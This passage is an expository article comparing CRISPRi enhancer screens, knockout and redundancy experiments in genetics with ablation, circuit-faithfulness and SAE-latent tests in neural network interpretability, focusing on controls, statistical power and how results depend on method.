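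Replication was good for strong effects and poor for weak ones. Of the 978 candidates in both experiments, 187 were hits in the pilot and 168 in the larger screen, with 105 in common, compared with about 32 expected by chance. Pairs found in both experiments had a median reduction in gene expression of 25%, against 13% for pairs found in only one. The team also retested 16 high-confidence pairs one at a time, by silencing or deleting the enhancer, and 13 behaved as expected. Deletion had larger effects than silencing. Expression of one enhancer's target gene fell by 21% in the screen and by 67% after deletion, so a CRISPRi effect can be much smaller than the enhancer's contribution.

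Another problem appeared in the positive controls, where silencing some promoters lowered the expression of other genes as well as their own. Apart from cases where promoters overlapped, these other genes were typically about 405,000 letters away, compared with 24,000 for enhancers and their genes. Gasperini and colleagues concluded that most of these effects were probably indirect, meaning that the first gene made less protein and this changed the second gene's expression.

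### Immune-disease elements in human T cells

A leukaemia line is a poor model of the cells in which most disease variants act. Moonen, Claringbould and colleagues (2026), in *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function*, ran a screen in CD4+ T cells, a type of immune cell, from three healthy donors. They chose 1,032 elements, most of them because they contained variants associated with at least one of 14 immune diseases and became more open when the T cells were activated. They silenced the elements using eight guides per element and measured about 1.5 million cells three days after reactivating them.

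Enhancers usually have weak effects, so the team used targeted Perturb-seq, which concentrates sequencing on a chosen list of genes. This detects smaller changes, but they had to decide beforehand which genes an element might affect. They combined five kinds of prediction into 4,928 candidate element-gene links. After excluding the promoter controls and 200 associations between different chromosomes, which were probably indirect, they had 626 significant pairs. Silencing the element lowered the gene's expression in 73% of these pairs and raised it in the rest.

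The screen also tested the predictions. Some came from expression associations, in which people with different alleles of a variant express a gene at different levels. Others came from ENCODE-rE2G, the model that Gschwind and colleagues used to map active elements. It is a logistic regression trained on CRISPR results from K562 cells, and it combines eight measurements, including how open an element is and how far it lies from the gene.

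| Basis for the predicted link | Share the screen confirmed |
| --- | --- |
| Expression associations in CD4+ T cells | 35% |
| ENCODE-rE2G | 32% |
| Inferred gene regulatory networks | 14% |
| Any of the five methods | 11% |
| None of them | 0.9% |

Expression associations were the most accurate but yielded only 123 predictions, and 74% of the confirmed ones involved elements close to their genes. Nearly 300 of the links predicted by ENCODE-rE2G were confirmed. Gschwind and colleagues had reported a higher precision, about 53%, on held-out CRISPR data from five cell lines. The two precision figures come from different selections of elements, and in both, a correct prediction can be counted as wrong if the effect is too weak to detect. Some researchers, including Gschwind, worked on both the model and the T-cell screen.

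A pair can be significant without involving an enhancer. Silencing can spread from the targeted site to a nearby promoter, or Cas9 can sit inside a gene and physically block the machinery that copies the gene into RNA. The element may also act on one gene, which then affects another. Moonen and colleagues therefore kept an effect on a distant gene only if silencing the element had no effect on a closer gene that could explain it. This left 172 pairs. They dropped a further 66 in which the element and gene were more than a million DNA letters apart, because these looked no different from non-significant pairs in their chemical marks or physical contact.

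The filter left 106 high-confidence pairs. The element activates the gene in 84 of them and represses it in 22. Many of the other 520 pairs are real effects of silencing a gene's own promoter, not false positives. The filter also removes any enhancer that acts on both a nearby gene and a distant one. It could still let through an indirect effect if the change in the intermediate gene was too small to detect.

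One of the filtered results is that three elements inside the gene *CLEC16A* control the neighbouring gene *DEXI* in T cells. The elements overlap noncoding variants associated with multiple sclerosis and other autoimmune diseases, and people with different alleles of these variants also differ in their expression of *DEXI*. Moonen and colleagues silenced the elements, and all three affected *DEXI* without affecting *CLEC16A*. The lack of effect on *CLEC16A* also argues against blocked transcription, which should have lowered *CLEC16A* first. *CLEC16A* could still be the relevant gene in another cell type.

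The team then tried to follow the effects further with a second screen that silenced 7,664 genes one at a time. Silencing *DEXI* changed the expression of the gene *SSB*, and silencing *SSB* changed the expression of 115 others, including several that bring amino acids into the cell. This path is much less certain than the link to *DEXI*, because a two-step path to a plausible gene is easy to find: two such steps from the 89 genes in the high-confidence pairs reach 56% of all the genes tested.

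### Controls and the errors they catch

Geneticists learned to ask for the following controls, most of which have counterparts in ablation experiments on networks.

| Control | Error it guards against |
| --- | --- |
| Non-targeting guides | Mistaking a response to the procedure, or a faulty statistical test, for an effect of the target |
| Several guides per target | Relying on a guide that does not work or that also acts elsewhere |
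| A check on knockdown | Reading a failed perturbation as evidence that the target does nothing |
| Positive controls | Trusting a screen that misses even known effects |
| A power estimate | Treating a small effect as no effect |
| Rescue with a resistant copy | Crediting the target with an effect that the guide has elsewhere |

Non-targeting guides can test the statistics directly. *Segmentally Duplicated Regulatory Elements Undergo Human-Specific Rewiring* describes a smaller CRISPRi screen that paired such guides with randomly chosen genes. Any hit from these pairs would have been a false positive, and there were none.

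Gasperini and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the choice of guides by designing a second pair for 377 candidates. The first pair produced hits for 109 of them, the second for 119, and both for 84. Each pair missed about a fifth of the 144 candidates that at least one pair detected, though some of the hits found by only one pair are probably false. They also targeted two candidates near the gene *GYPC*, so close together that CRISPRi should silence both at once. Targeting one lowered *GYPC* expression, but targeting the other had no apparent effect, perhaps because of a bad guide.

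When the target is a gene, researchers can check knockdown by measuring its RNA. In the gene screen by Moonen and colleagues, 79% of guides significantly lowered their target's expression, so about a fifth had no detectable effect on it. Enhancer screens lack this direct check because they measure nothing at the silenced element. They have to rely on positive controls, usually promoters, whose effects are easy to detect. Gasperini and colleagues detected the expected effect for 97% of their promoters, but that is weak evidence that they would detect the effect of an enhancer that contributes a tenth of a gene's expression.

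A screen's power to detect a real effect depends on how many cells carry the guide, how deeply the laboratory sequences each cell and how strongly the cells express the gene. In *PerturbPlan*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) calculated that the design Gasperini and colleagues used had an average power of 0.62 to detect a 25% change. They also cite an estimate that the screen had good power to detect changes of 5–10%, which seem to be common among enhancers, for only about 10% of pairs.

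If one in ten candidates regulates a given gene, a null result from a test with a power of 0.62 lowers a candidate's probability of regulating it from 10% to about 4%. With a power of 0.1, the probability falls only to about 9%. Power can also vary widely within one screen. In *CRISPRi screening in cultured human astrocytes*, the number of cells per enhancer ranged from 65 to 1,301, so a null result could be far weaker evidence for one enhancer than for another.

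Higher statistical power is affordable for some designs. Niu and colleagues estimate that a screen of about 6,000 enhancers needs 233,000 cells and $29,000 to detect 20% changes with a power of 0.8. Silencing about 10,000 genes with one guide per cell would need 13.9 million cells and $1.7 million.

In a rescue test, the experimenter silences a gene and then adds a copy that the guide cannot recognise. If the cells return to normal, the loss of that gene caused the effect; if they do not, the guide may have acted on something else. Rescue is much harder for an enhancer, because the experimenter would have to put a resistant version back in the same place in the chromosome. Adding extra copies of the enhancer's target gene tests only whether that gene accounts for the downstream effects in the cell.

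### The MELK case

MELK is an enzyme that many tumours make in large amounts. More than a dozen publications reported that cancer cells need it to multiply. Most of the evidence came from RNA interference, an older method that destroys a gene's RNA, and from drugs that inhibit the enzyme. By 2017, one of these drugs, OTS167, was in four clinical trials.

Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2017) used the cutting form of Cas9 to break the gene MELK in *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*. They designed seven guides and confirmed by sequencing that a median of 80% of the target sites carried mutations. The cells grew normally. In a melanoma line, the population doubled every 16.8 hours with MELK guides and every 16.9 with control guides.

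Cells might have adapted to losing MELK before the measurements began, so Lin and colleagues also mixed edited and unedited cells in 13 cancer cell lines and followed the mixtures from the start. Guides for two genes essential to DNA replication became 5 to 100 times rarer in breast cancer lines as the edited cells died or grew more slowly. No MELK guide became more than 2.5 times rarer in any line, and control guides often declined by as much.

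The most damaging result came from the drug OTS167, which stopped the growth of cells with and without MELK at about the same dose. The drug does bind MELK, but it must kill the cells without MELK by acting on something else.

Two kinds of evidence had supported MELK as a cancer target, and both appear to have been wrong for separate reasons. Some of the researchers who proposed the target in 2014 later joined Huang and colleagues in refuting it, according to the commentary *Challenges in validating candidate therapeutic targets in cancer*. They attributed the earlier results mainly to RNA interference acting on unintended genes. Such errors can be systematic, and repeating an experiment with more reagents of the same kind doesn't help if they share an off-target effect. Lin and colleagues cite a screen for genes involved in a cell-division checkpoint in which all 34 of the top reagents had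 accidentally lowered expression of the same gene, *MAD2*.

Cells make most of their MELK while dividing, so fast-growing tumours contain more of it, which explains the original correlation. The follow-up paper *MELK expression correlates with tumor mitotic activity but is not required for cancer growth* makes this point. A knockdown check can mislead for the same reason, because any treatment that stops cells dividing will lower MELK, even if it acts on another gene.

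Whether cancer cells need MELK is still partly disputed. *The role of MELK in cancer*, a recent review, reports that depleting MELK had little effect on breast cancer cells in crowded cultures but markedly reduced the ability of sparsely plated cells to form colonies. The CRISPR results therefore support the claim that the tested lines do not need MELK to grow under ordinary laboratory conditions, but not the broader claim that cancer cells do not need it.

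### False hits from cutting DNA

In a screen for genes that cancer cells need, cutting DNA can make a gene look essential when it is not. Cancer cells often carry extra copies of a stretch of DNA, sometimes many, and a guide that matches the stretch cuts every copy. The cell responds to the breaks by dividing more slowly or dying, so any gene in the stretch can look essential, even one the cell does not express. Lin and colleagues cite Aguirre and colleagues, who showed in 2016 that this response depends on the number of copies and not on the gene.

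A non-targeting guide does not control for the harm caused by cutting DNA, because it makes no cut. Lin and colleagues used guides that cut a harmless site, and even these typically became 1.2 to 2 times rarer in breast cancer lines. For an amplified gene, a better control would cut harmless DNA that is present in equally many copies. This harm makes genes look more important than they are, so it cannot explain why cells without MELK grew normally. CRISPRi avoids the problem because its disabled Cas9 does not break DNA.

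### From an element to a single letter

A GWAS variant usually changes one DNA letter, while CRISPRi silences a thousand or more. The 844 disease-linked elements in the T-cell screen contained 4,724 variants, or more than five each on average. Silencing an element cannot show which of its variants matter, if any. A variant may also raise an enhancer's activity, whereas CRISPRi lowers it.

In *Integrated genomic analysis and CRISPRi implicates EGFR in Alzheimer's disease risk*, Leung, Kuksa and colleagues (2025) used CRISPRi in a human microglial cell line (microglia are the brain's immune cells) to confirm that a stretch of DNA regulates the gene *EGFR*. The stretch contains a variant whose risk allele is associated with higher *EGFR* expression in several brain datasets. The experiment did not test whether the variant changes the activity of that stretch, so the claim that the risk allele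 raises *EGFR* expression still rests on those associations and on computer predictions.

A reporter assay can supply some of the missing evidence, because it compares the two alleles directly. In *Integrative functional genomics reveals transcriptional regulatory function of risk alleles for metabolic liver disease*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested both alleles of 5,369 variants in reporters, then used CRISPRi to silence the regions around eight of the variants that had an effect. Silencing reduced the expression of more than 90% of the predicted target genes. Together, the methods show that the difference between alleles can affect expression and that the surrounding region regulates genes in place, but they don't replace the genome edit that Siraj and colleagues consider conclusive.

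The reporter results also depended on the type of cell and its conditions. Of the variants that had an effect, more than half had it in only one of two liver cell types. The team gave one of these cell types fatty acids to imitate a diseased liver, and about a third of the effects depended on whether the fatty acids were present.

Silencing experiments can also miss DNA elements that regulate a gene. Moonen and colleagues measured T cells three days after reactivation, so they could have missed an element that acts in the first few hours. Gasperini and colleagues point out that experiments in a stable cell line will miss any enhancer that cells need to switch a gene on during development but not to keep it on afterwards. Silencing a single enhancer can also show no effect because backup enhancers keep the gene's expression up.

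## Ablation and circuit tests in networks

Ablation is the network counterpart of silencing DNA in place, but a network component, unlike an enhancer, has no natural inactive state. Later layers use the component's output on every run, so the researcher must replace it with another value, and the measured effect depends on that value.

### Choosing a replacement value

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the usual replacements for a component's output: zero, its average over many inputs, and its value on a random other input (resample ablation). It adds optimal ablation, which uses the constant that keeps the network's predictions as close as possible to the originals.

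Suppose a component outputs −2 on half of all prompts and 4 on the other half. In one network the final output is this value, and in another it is the value squared. The table shows the average squared change in the final output after each kind of ablation.

| Replacement | Output is the value | Output is the value squared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 10 | 136 |
| Mean (1) | 9 | 117 |
| Resampled (−2 or 4) | 18 | 72 |
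| Optimal (1 in the first network, 3.16 in the second) | 9 | 36 |

The component behaves identically in both networks, but resampling gives the largest effect in the first and zero ablation gives the largest effect in the second.

Li and Janson explain such gaps by separating deletion, the loss of what the component conveyed about the input, from spoofing, the harm from false information in the replacement. The false information can make the network treat the input as a different one or put the network in a state that never arose in training. In the second network, no constant can bring the change below 36, so the other 100 points under zero ablation are spoofing. Li and Janson also measured single components of GPT-2 Small on sentences like the Mary-and-John example. For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 33% of the effect under mean ablation, 18% of that under resampling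 and 11% of that under zero ablation, so by their definition the older methods mostly measured spoofing.

The choice of replacement also changes what the ablation tests. Every Mary-and-John sentence calls for a name, so any signal that a name comes next is the same in all of them, and mean ablation preserves it while zero ablation removes it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, therefore recommend zero ablation for finding the whole mechanism, including the choice to output a name, and mean ablation for finding only the part that picks the right name. Zero ablation also tends to produce larger circuits. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) suggests that zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb later ones that matter.

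A poorly chosen replacement value can make a circuit look ineffective. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes 67 attention heads that, with the later MLPs, appear to let a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. When the researchers replaced the other heads' outputs at the answer position with averages over ordinary text, the model's margin for the right answer fell from 1.13 to −0.79. They stress that this result depends heavily on the replacement value.

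### Three criteria for a circuit

To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and compare what remains with the full model. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for the Mary-and-John task and three criteria for evaluating it. In the definitions of these criteria, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F(X) is the average performance when only the components in X run normally. Performance is the logit (the model's raw score) for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one. "C without K" means the circuit with a group of components K also ablated.

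- **Faithfulness:** F(C) is close to F(M). Researchers often report it as a percentage, 100 × F(C) ÷ F(M).
- **Completeness:** for every group K in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there is some group K of the others for which |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large.

Suppose heads A and B can each supply the answer alone. A circuit containing only A is faithful but not complete, because removing A disables the circuit while the full model still answers through B. A circuit containing both is complete, and it is also minimal because each head matters once the other is removed, even though removing only one changes nothing. Completeness is hard to establish because a circuit of 26 components has about 67 million subsets, so researchers check only some of them.

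Minimality can be stronger or weaker. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example of a circuit with three components, where removing any one breaks the circuit but removing the second and third together leaves a faithful circuit. This can happen when two components cancel each other's effects. Pruning one component at a time would keep all three and miss the smaller circuit that contains only the first.

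### Testing a proposed algorithm

A circuit shows where a computation happens but not which algorithm it follows, so researchers use interchange interventions to test a proposed algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first adds the first two and stores the sum in a certain place. The researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, copies the activation from that place, and inserts it into a run on 1, 2 and 3. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) explain in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that interchange intervention accuracy measures how well the network's outputs match the algorithm's after these swaps. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions that score well on this test, so the objections to DAS also apply to a high score from a trained direction.

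Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 as a stricter test. The researcher states a hypothesis about what information each part of the network uses, then replaces each activation with one from another input that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true. If a head supposedly uses only the first name in a sentence, its activation can come from any other sentence with the same first name. Parts that supposedly don't matter get activations from random inputs. A correct hypothesis should leave performance intact, but the trivial hypothesis that everything matters also does, because it allows no replacements. The method treats every path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the full test impractical.

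### Faithfulness scores depend on the method

The original faithfulness score for the Mary-and-John circuit was 87%. Miller and colleagues recalculated it with small, reasonable changes to the method. Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole components, raised the score substantially. The version that best matches the published hypothesis also keeps the circuit's connections only at the word positions the original researchers specified, and its median score was well over 100%. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and higher when the mean was computed over more sentences.

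A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives a faithfulness of 98%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Miller and colleagues found prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent and took the spread as a sign that the circuit fails on many individual prompts.

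*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) offers a more benign explanation for the extreme scores. It found that they usually come from prompts on which the full model has almost no preference, so the calculation divides by a number near zero. The raw gap between circuit and model tends to be smaller on those prompts. Reporting the raw gap next to the percentage would show whether an extreme score comes from a large gap or from division by a number near zero.

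Even when a network's mechanism is known, two ablation methods can give different results that are each correct for a different definition of the task. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a written program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection seems necessary under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but unnecessary under resampling, which replaces it with an exact copy.

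Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into significance tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two circuits in compiled networks passed every test. The four from trained transformers did less well:

| Task of the circuit | Performs like the model | Removing it removes the ability | No unnecessary connections |
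| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Naming the next variable in code documentation | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Mary-and-John sentences | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Choosing a later year | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The first test requires the circuit and the model to outperform each other about equally often. A circuit that is slightly worse on nearly every prompt fails, however small the gap, so failing this test is not very damaging. For the last test, Shi and colleagues set a standard for "unnecessary" by adding random paths to each circuit, removing one connection from each path and recording the change in performance. A connection in the original circuit fails if removing it has no more effect than removing one from a random path. They also corrected for the number of connections tested. In the later-year circuit, they could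 delete about half of the connections without losing faithfulness.

Passing the first two tests means only that the data did not reveal a difference, which is more likely with few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests miss a real failure. The circuits for Mary-and-John sentences and later years failed, but they were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the full model.

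### Circuits that change with the data

Researchers usually present one circuit from one set of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether they would find the same circuit again. They used bootstrap resampling, which draws a new set of prompts from the old one with some repeated and others left out, and ran the whole search on each of 100 such sets. Their overlap score, the Jaccard index, is

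J = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in either circuit

Across three models and three tasks, the average was 0.56. Two circuits of 100 connections with that score share about 72.

Some of this variation comes from the network itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With the fast gradient-based approximations that most searches use, the standard deviation exceeded the mean. Results also varied with the search settings. In one version of Llama 3.2, some reasonable settings produced circuits whose overlap with the typical circuit was below 0.1.

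Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap score of at least 0.8 across at least 100 resamples before calling a circuit stable. This threshold is strict for small circuits, since two six-connection circuits that share five connections score only 0.71. It also does not measure how well a circuit explains the model's behaviour. For the Mary-and-John task, the Llama circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on 69–82% of prompts, so their instability partly reflects their failure to explain that behaviour.

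Wu and colleagues showed that a better search can reduce the variation. The older method multiplies the total change in an activation by an average gradient. Their method follows the activation step by step as the input changes and multiplies each gradient by the activation's change in that step. Its circuits overlapped at least as much as the older method's, and often more.

Rewording a prompt can change the circuit that researchers find. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit in GPT-2 Small for each prompt individually, on a task that requires a verb to agree with its noun. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped heavily within each group but almost not at all between groups. A circuit averaged over all the templates would therefore mix two mechanisms. Similarly, in genetics, an average over liver cells and neurons would describe neither cell type. Wu and colleagues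 conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because no one can list all the ways to phrase the task.

Méloux and colleagues, however, found an average overlap of 0.80 between circuits when they paraphrased prompts. The two results may be compatible, because Méloux's team compared circuits from whole sets of prompts, and averaging could hide differences between templates. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that even swapping in equivalent examples can change a circuit substantially, and proposes methods with guaranteed stability.

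### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Even a stable circuit may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each allowed several interpretations of what its units computed. Two algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, each in more than one part of the network. Perfect scores therefore did not identify the mechanism, even without sampling error.

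Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, trained a search to find a circuit for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, then looked for an alternative by running it again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, about twice as many as two random circuits of those sizes would share. Each produced the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. They also found a circuit of three connections, but none of the three was indispensable, because the search found another good circuit when they removed any one of them.

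Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms support the task at the same time during normal operation, but their results give some reason for doubt. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial or other parts of the network interfere with the second circuit. Either way, the second circuit is not an independent backup. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal caused failure. A trained search through about 32,500 connections can find a subnetwork that can do the task in isolation, but this does not show that the intact model uses it. Finding a second circuit still undermines any claim that a circuit must be the mechanism because it is small and faithful.

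Whether a circuit is unique may also depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took the neuron groups that a typical demonstration would report and tested every subset of them in pretrained language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

### Controls borrowed from CRISPR screens

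Most controls from CRISPR screens have a counterpart in neural network experiments. The pairings below are an inference, and the last column is a rough judgement of current practice.

| Control in a screen | Network version | Current use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-targeting guides | Ablating random components, or making random changes of the same size | Random components fairly common, matched sizes rare |
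| Several guides per target | Several replacement values, search settings or SAE dictionaries | Mostly in papers about methods |
| Check on knockdown | Measuring whether the ablation changed the activation | Rare |
| Positive controls | Networks with known circuits | Common for testing search methods |
| Rescue | Restoring an activation after the ablation | Restoration common, but rarely as a check on an ablation |
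| Power estimate | Calculating how many prompts an effect requires | Rare |

Experiments on a network need no control for harm from the procedure itself, because replacing an activation with an identical copy changes nothing. They do need a comparison for the size of the effect. Shi and colleagues found that removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random connections from outside it. But many components write very little to the residual stream, so having a larger effect than a random one may be easy. A stricter comparison would move the activation equally far in another direction. That direction should come from real differences between inputs, because one chosen at random may have little effect on later layers.

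For two of the circuits, Shi and colleagues found that removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the circuit. This happened when they took replacement values from a similar prompt, but not when they used zeros, probably because replacing everything amounts to running the model on the other prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes conflicting values from the two prompts.

Using several ablation methods, like using several guide RNAs, offers little protection if they share a fault. Mean ablation and resampling both make the position-carrying connection in the compiled transformer appear unnecessary, because both preserve information that never varies. Adding zero ablation, which removes that information, is more informative than adding a third method that preserves it. For SAE latents, the equivalent is to repeat the ablation with dictionaries of different sizes and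 sparsity. Miller and colleagues compared seven published circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation method, so differences between their scores are hard to interpret.

Checking knockdown is especially important for SAE latents, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows using a toy model that compresses 32 artificial features into eight dimensions. The model represents 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs on the model's activations and matched each of these 22 features to the latent with the most similar direction. In the better SAE, every feature had a close match, but two of the matched latents were never active when their feature was present. Ablating them had no effect because they were already at zero.

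Steering with the same latents worked well. The toy model had represented two features as opposite directions on one axis. The SAE learned a single latent for the axis, and because its encoder allows only positive activity, the latent responds to only one of the features. When Bal forced one such latent to a negative value, the output for the undetected feature rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. Across two SAEs, five pairs of features behaved this way, with steering ratios of 143 to 310 and ablation effects of exactly zero.

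Without the check, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the toy model does not use the direction to represent the feature. The ablation failed in the same way as a guide that never silences its target. The steering result also has a weakness, because the SAE never produces a negative activity by itself.

Bal's evidence for the five pairs comes from one training run in a toy setting. The paper's headline figure, that up to 77% of recovered features are inert, is also wrong by the paper's own standard, because it comes from 17 of 22 matches in a deliberately degraded SAE, only one of which was similar enough to qualify as recovered. In a rerun, three of the 18 latents that qualified were inert. In an SAE for GPT-2 Small, one of seven matched latents was never active, but seven is too small a sample to estimate a rate. Checking for inert latents takes little compute, since it only requires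 running the encoder on texts that contain the feature and counting how often the latent is active.

Rescue is much easier in a network than in a cell. After ablating a head, a researcher can restore the original value of an activation that the head supposedly affects. If the model's original answer returns, the effect probably ran through that activation. The restored activation has to be specific, because restoring the whole residual stream at a later layer brings back the answer regardless of which route the effect took.

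Restoration can also miss necessary parts, so a failed restoration does not show that a component is irrelevant. Suppose component C produces the answer only when it receives signals from both A and B. Breaking any of the three in a normal run destroys the answer. In a run where all three are broken, restoring A or B alone does not recover the answer, but restoring C alone does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes this asymmetry.

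Power is cheap in a network because rerunning a prompt gives the same result, so the only variation is between prompts. A standard approximation for the number of prompts needed is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (standard deviation of the effect ÷ mean effect)²

where z₁ depends on the significance threshold and z₂ on the power. For a power of 0.8 and a threshold corrected for 32,500 connections, the first factor is about 32. A connection whose effect varies across prompts by as much as its mean needs about 32 prompts. If the standard deviation is ten times the mean, it needs about 3,200, which is still affordable for a small model. More prompts will not help, however, if another component takes over on every one of them.

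## Redundancy and interacting parts

An experimenter who removes one part at a time can miss a part's importance if another part can do the same job. Suppose an output is 1 if either of two parts, A and B, is active, and 0 if neither is. When both are active, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the joint effect among the parts. Starting with no parts, they are added one at a time, and each part's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the output over every possible order. A raises the output from 0 to 1 if it is added first and changes nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley value is ½, as is B's.

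| Rule for an output of 1 | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Effect of removing both | Shapley value of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either part is active | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Both parts are active | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

The effects of removing each part alone sum to zero under the first rule and to twice the full effect under the second. The Shapley values sum to the full effect under both rules, but they are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell whether the parts can replace each other or only work together.

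### Backup enhancers in mouse limbs

Osterwalder, Barozzi and colleagues deleted ten enhancers from mice, one at a time, in *Enhancer redundancy provides phenotypic robustness in mammalian development* (2018). Each enhancer was active in the developing limb, had changed little during evolution and lay near a gene required for limb development. None of the deletions visibly altered the limb skeleton, and nine had no significant effect on the expression of the nearby gene.

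The ten enhancers included three pairs, each near a single gene. Deleting both enhancers near *Gli3* gave the mice an extra digit on each forelimb, and deleting both near *Shox2* reduced bone growth in the femur. Deleting the third pair, near *Sox9*, still produced no defect, so a null result for a pair is not conclusive either.

Osterwalder and colleagues also tested single enhancers in mice with only one working copy of the target gene. Mice with one working copy of *Gli3* have a slightly split thumb. Deleting either enhancer as well gave them a sixth digit, and deleting both gave them several extra digits. Each enhancer therefore has an effect, but an animal with two working copies of the gene can do without it.

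A threshold would explain this pattern. Suppose each enhancer supplies 30% of a gene's expression, other elements supply 40%, and a limb needs 60% to develop normally. Losing one enhancer leaves 70%, which is enough, but losing both leaves only 40%. With one working gene copy, the limb starts at 50%, and losing one enhancer from that copy leaves 35%. Whether parts appear to interact therefore depends on what the experimenter measures. Here the enhancers' effects on expression add up, but an experimenter who looks only at the limb sees two redundant parts.

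Other mouse experiments found large drops in gene expression without visible defects. According to *Differential Etv2 threshold requirement for endothelial and erythropoietic development*, deleting an enhancer of *Etv2* cut the gene's expression by about 60%, yet the mice appeared normal. Embryos died only when the other copy of the gene was also missing. *Spatial regulation by multiple Gremlin1 enhancers provides digit development with cis-regulatory robustness* reports that mice still grew five digits after losing about 80% of *Grem1* expression.

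Examining the animal more closely can also reveal effects. Biologists had considered some enhancers near the brain gene *Arx* dispensable because mice survived without them. *The hypothesis of ultraconserved enhancer dispensability overturned* reports that some of these mice weighed up to 15% less during development, and that some had brain abnormalities, including a 62% loss of one type of neuron.

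Backup enhancers may be very common. Osterwalder and colleagues matched enhancers to genes by their activity across mouse tissues and found 1,058 genes with at least five enhancers active in the same tissue. These matches are correlational, so they suggest possible redundancy but don't demonstrate it.

### Knockouts that trigger compensation

In other cases, the organism changes in response to the loss of a gene. Zebrafish researchers noticed this when two ways of disabling a gene gave different results. A knockout mutates the gene itself, while a knockdown blocks its RNA, usually with a synthetic molecule called a morpholino. In 2015, Rossi and colleagues found that fish with a mutated *egfl7* gene had no obvious defects, whereas fish with the knockdown had severely malformed blood vessels. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* reports that the mutants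 had increased expression of related genes, the Emilins, and the knockdown fish did not.

There are two explanations for such discrepancies. The morpholino may be toxic or act on other genes, in which case the healthy mutant is the better guide, or the mutant may have compensated, in which case the knockdown is. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, trace reports of compensation after a knockout back to yeast experiments in 1969. The more recent review *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* says that the discrepancies often come from off-target or toxic effects, but that some mutants do compensate, sometimes only at certain ages.

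An experimenter can test whether a knockdown reagent acts through genes other than its target by giving it to a mutant that already lacks the target. If the damage comes from other genes, the reagent should also harm the mutant. *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* describes this test on a gene whose knockdown stunts blood vessels. Mutants injected with the knockdown reagent, a morpholino, grew significantly longer arteries than fish with one or two normal copies of the gene, which suggests that much of the original damage came from losing *tmem33*. The drug test that undermined MELK as a cancer target used the same logic.

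In the best-studied form of compensation, the decay of defective RNA from the mutated gene triggers the response, not the loss of the protein. *Partial sequence identity in a 25-nucleotide long element is sufficient* notes that deleting the whole gene does not trigger the response, since no RNA remains to decay, and that the response can make a defect worse. Because this mechanism depends on the decay of defective RNA, it should not explain the healthy limbs of the enhancer-deletion mice, whose genes still make normal RNA, and CRISPR interference should not trigger it.

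### Interactions between nearby variants

Variants can also change each other's effects. To test a pair, a laboratory measures a piece of DNA with neither variant, with each one alone and with both:

interaction = activity(both) − activity(first) − activity(second) + activity(neither)

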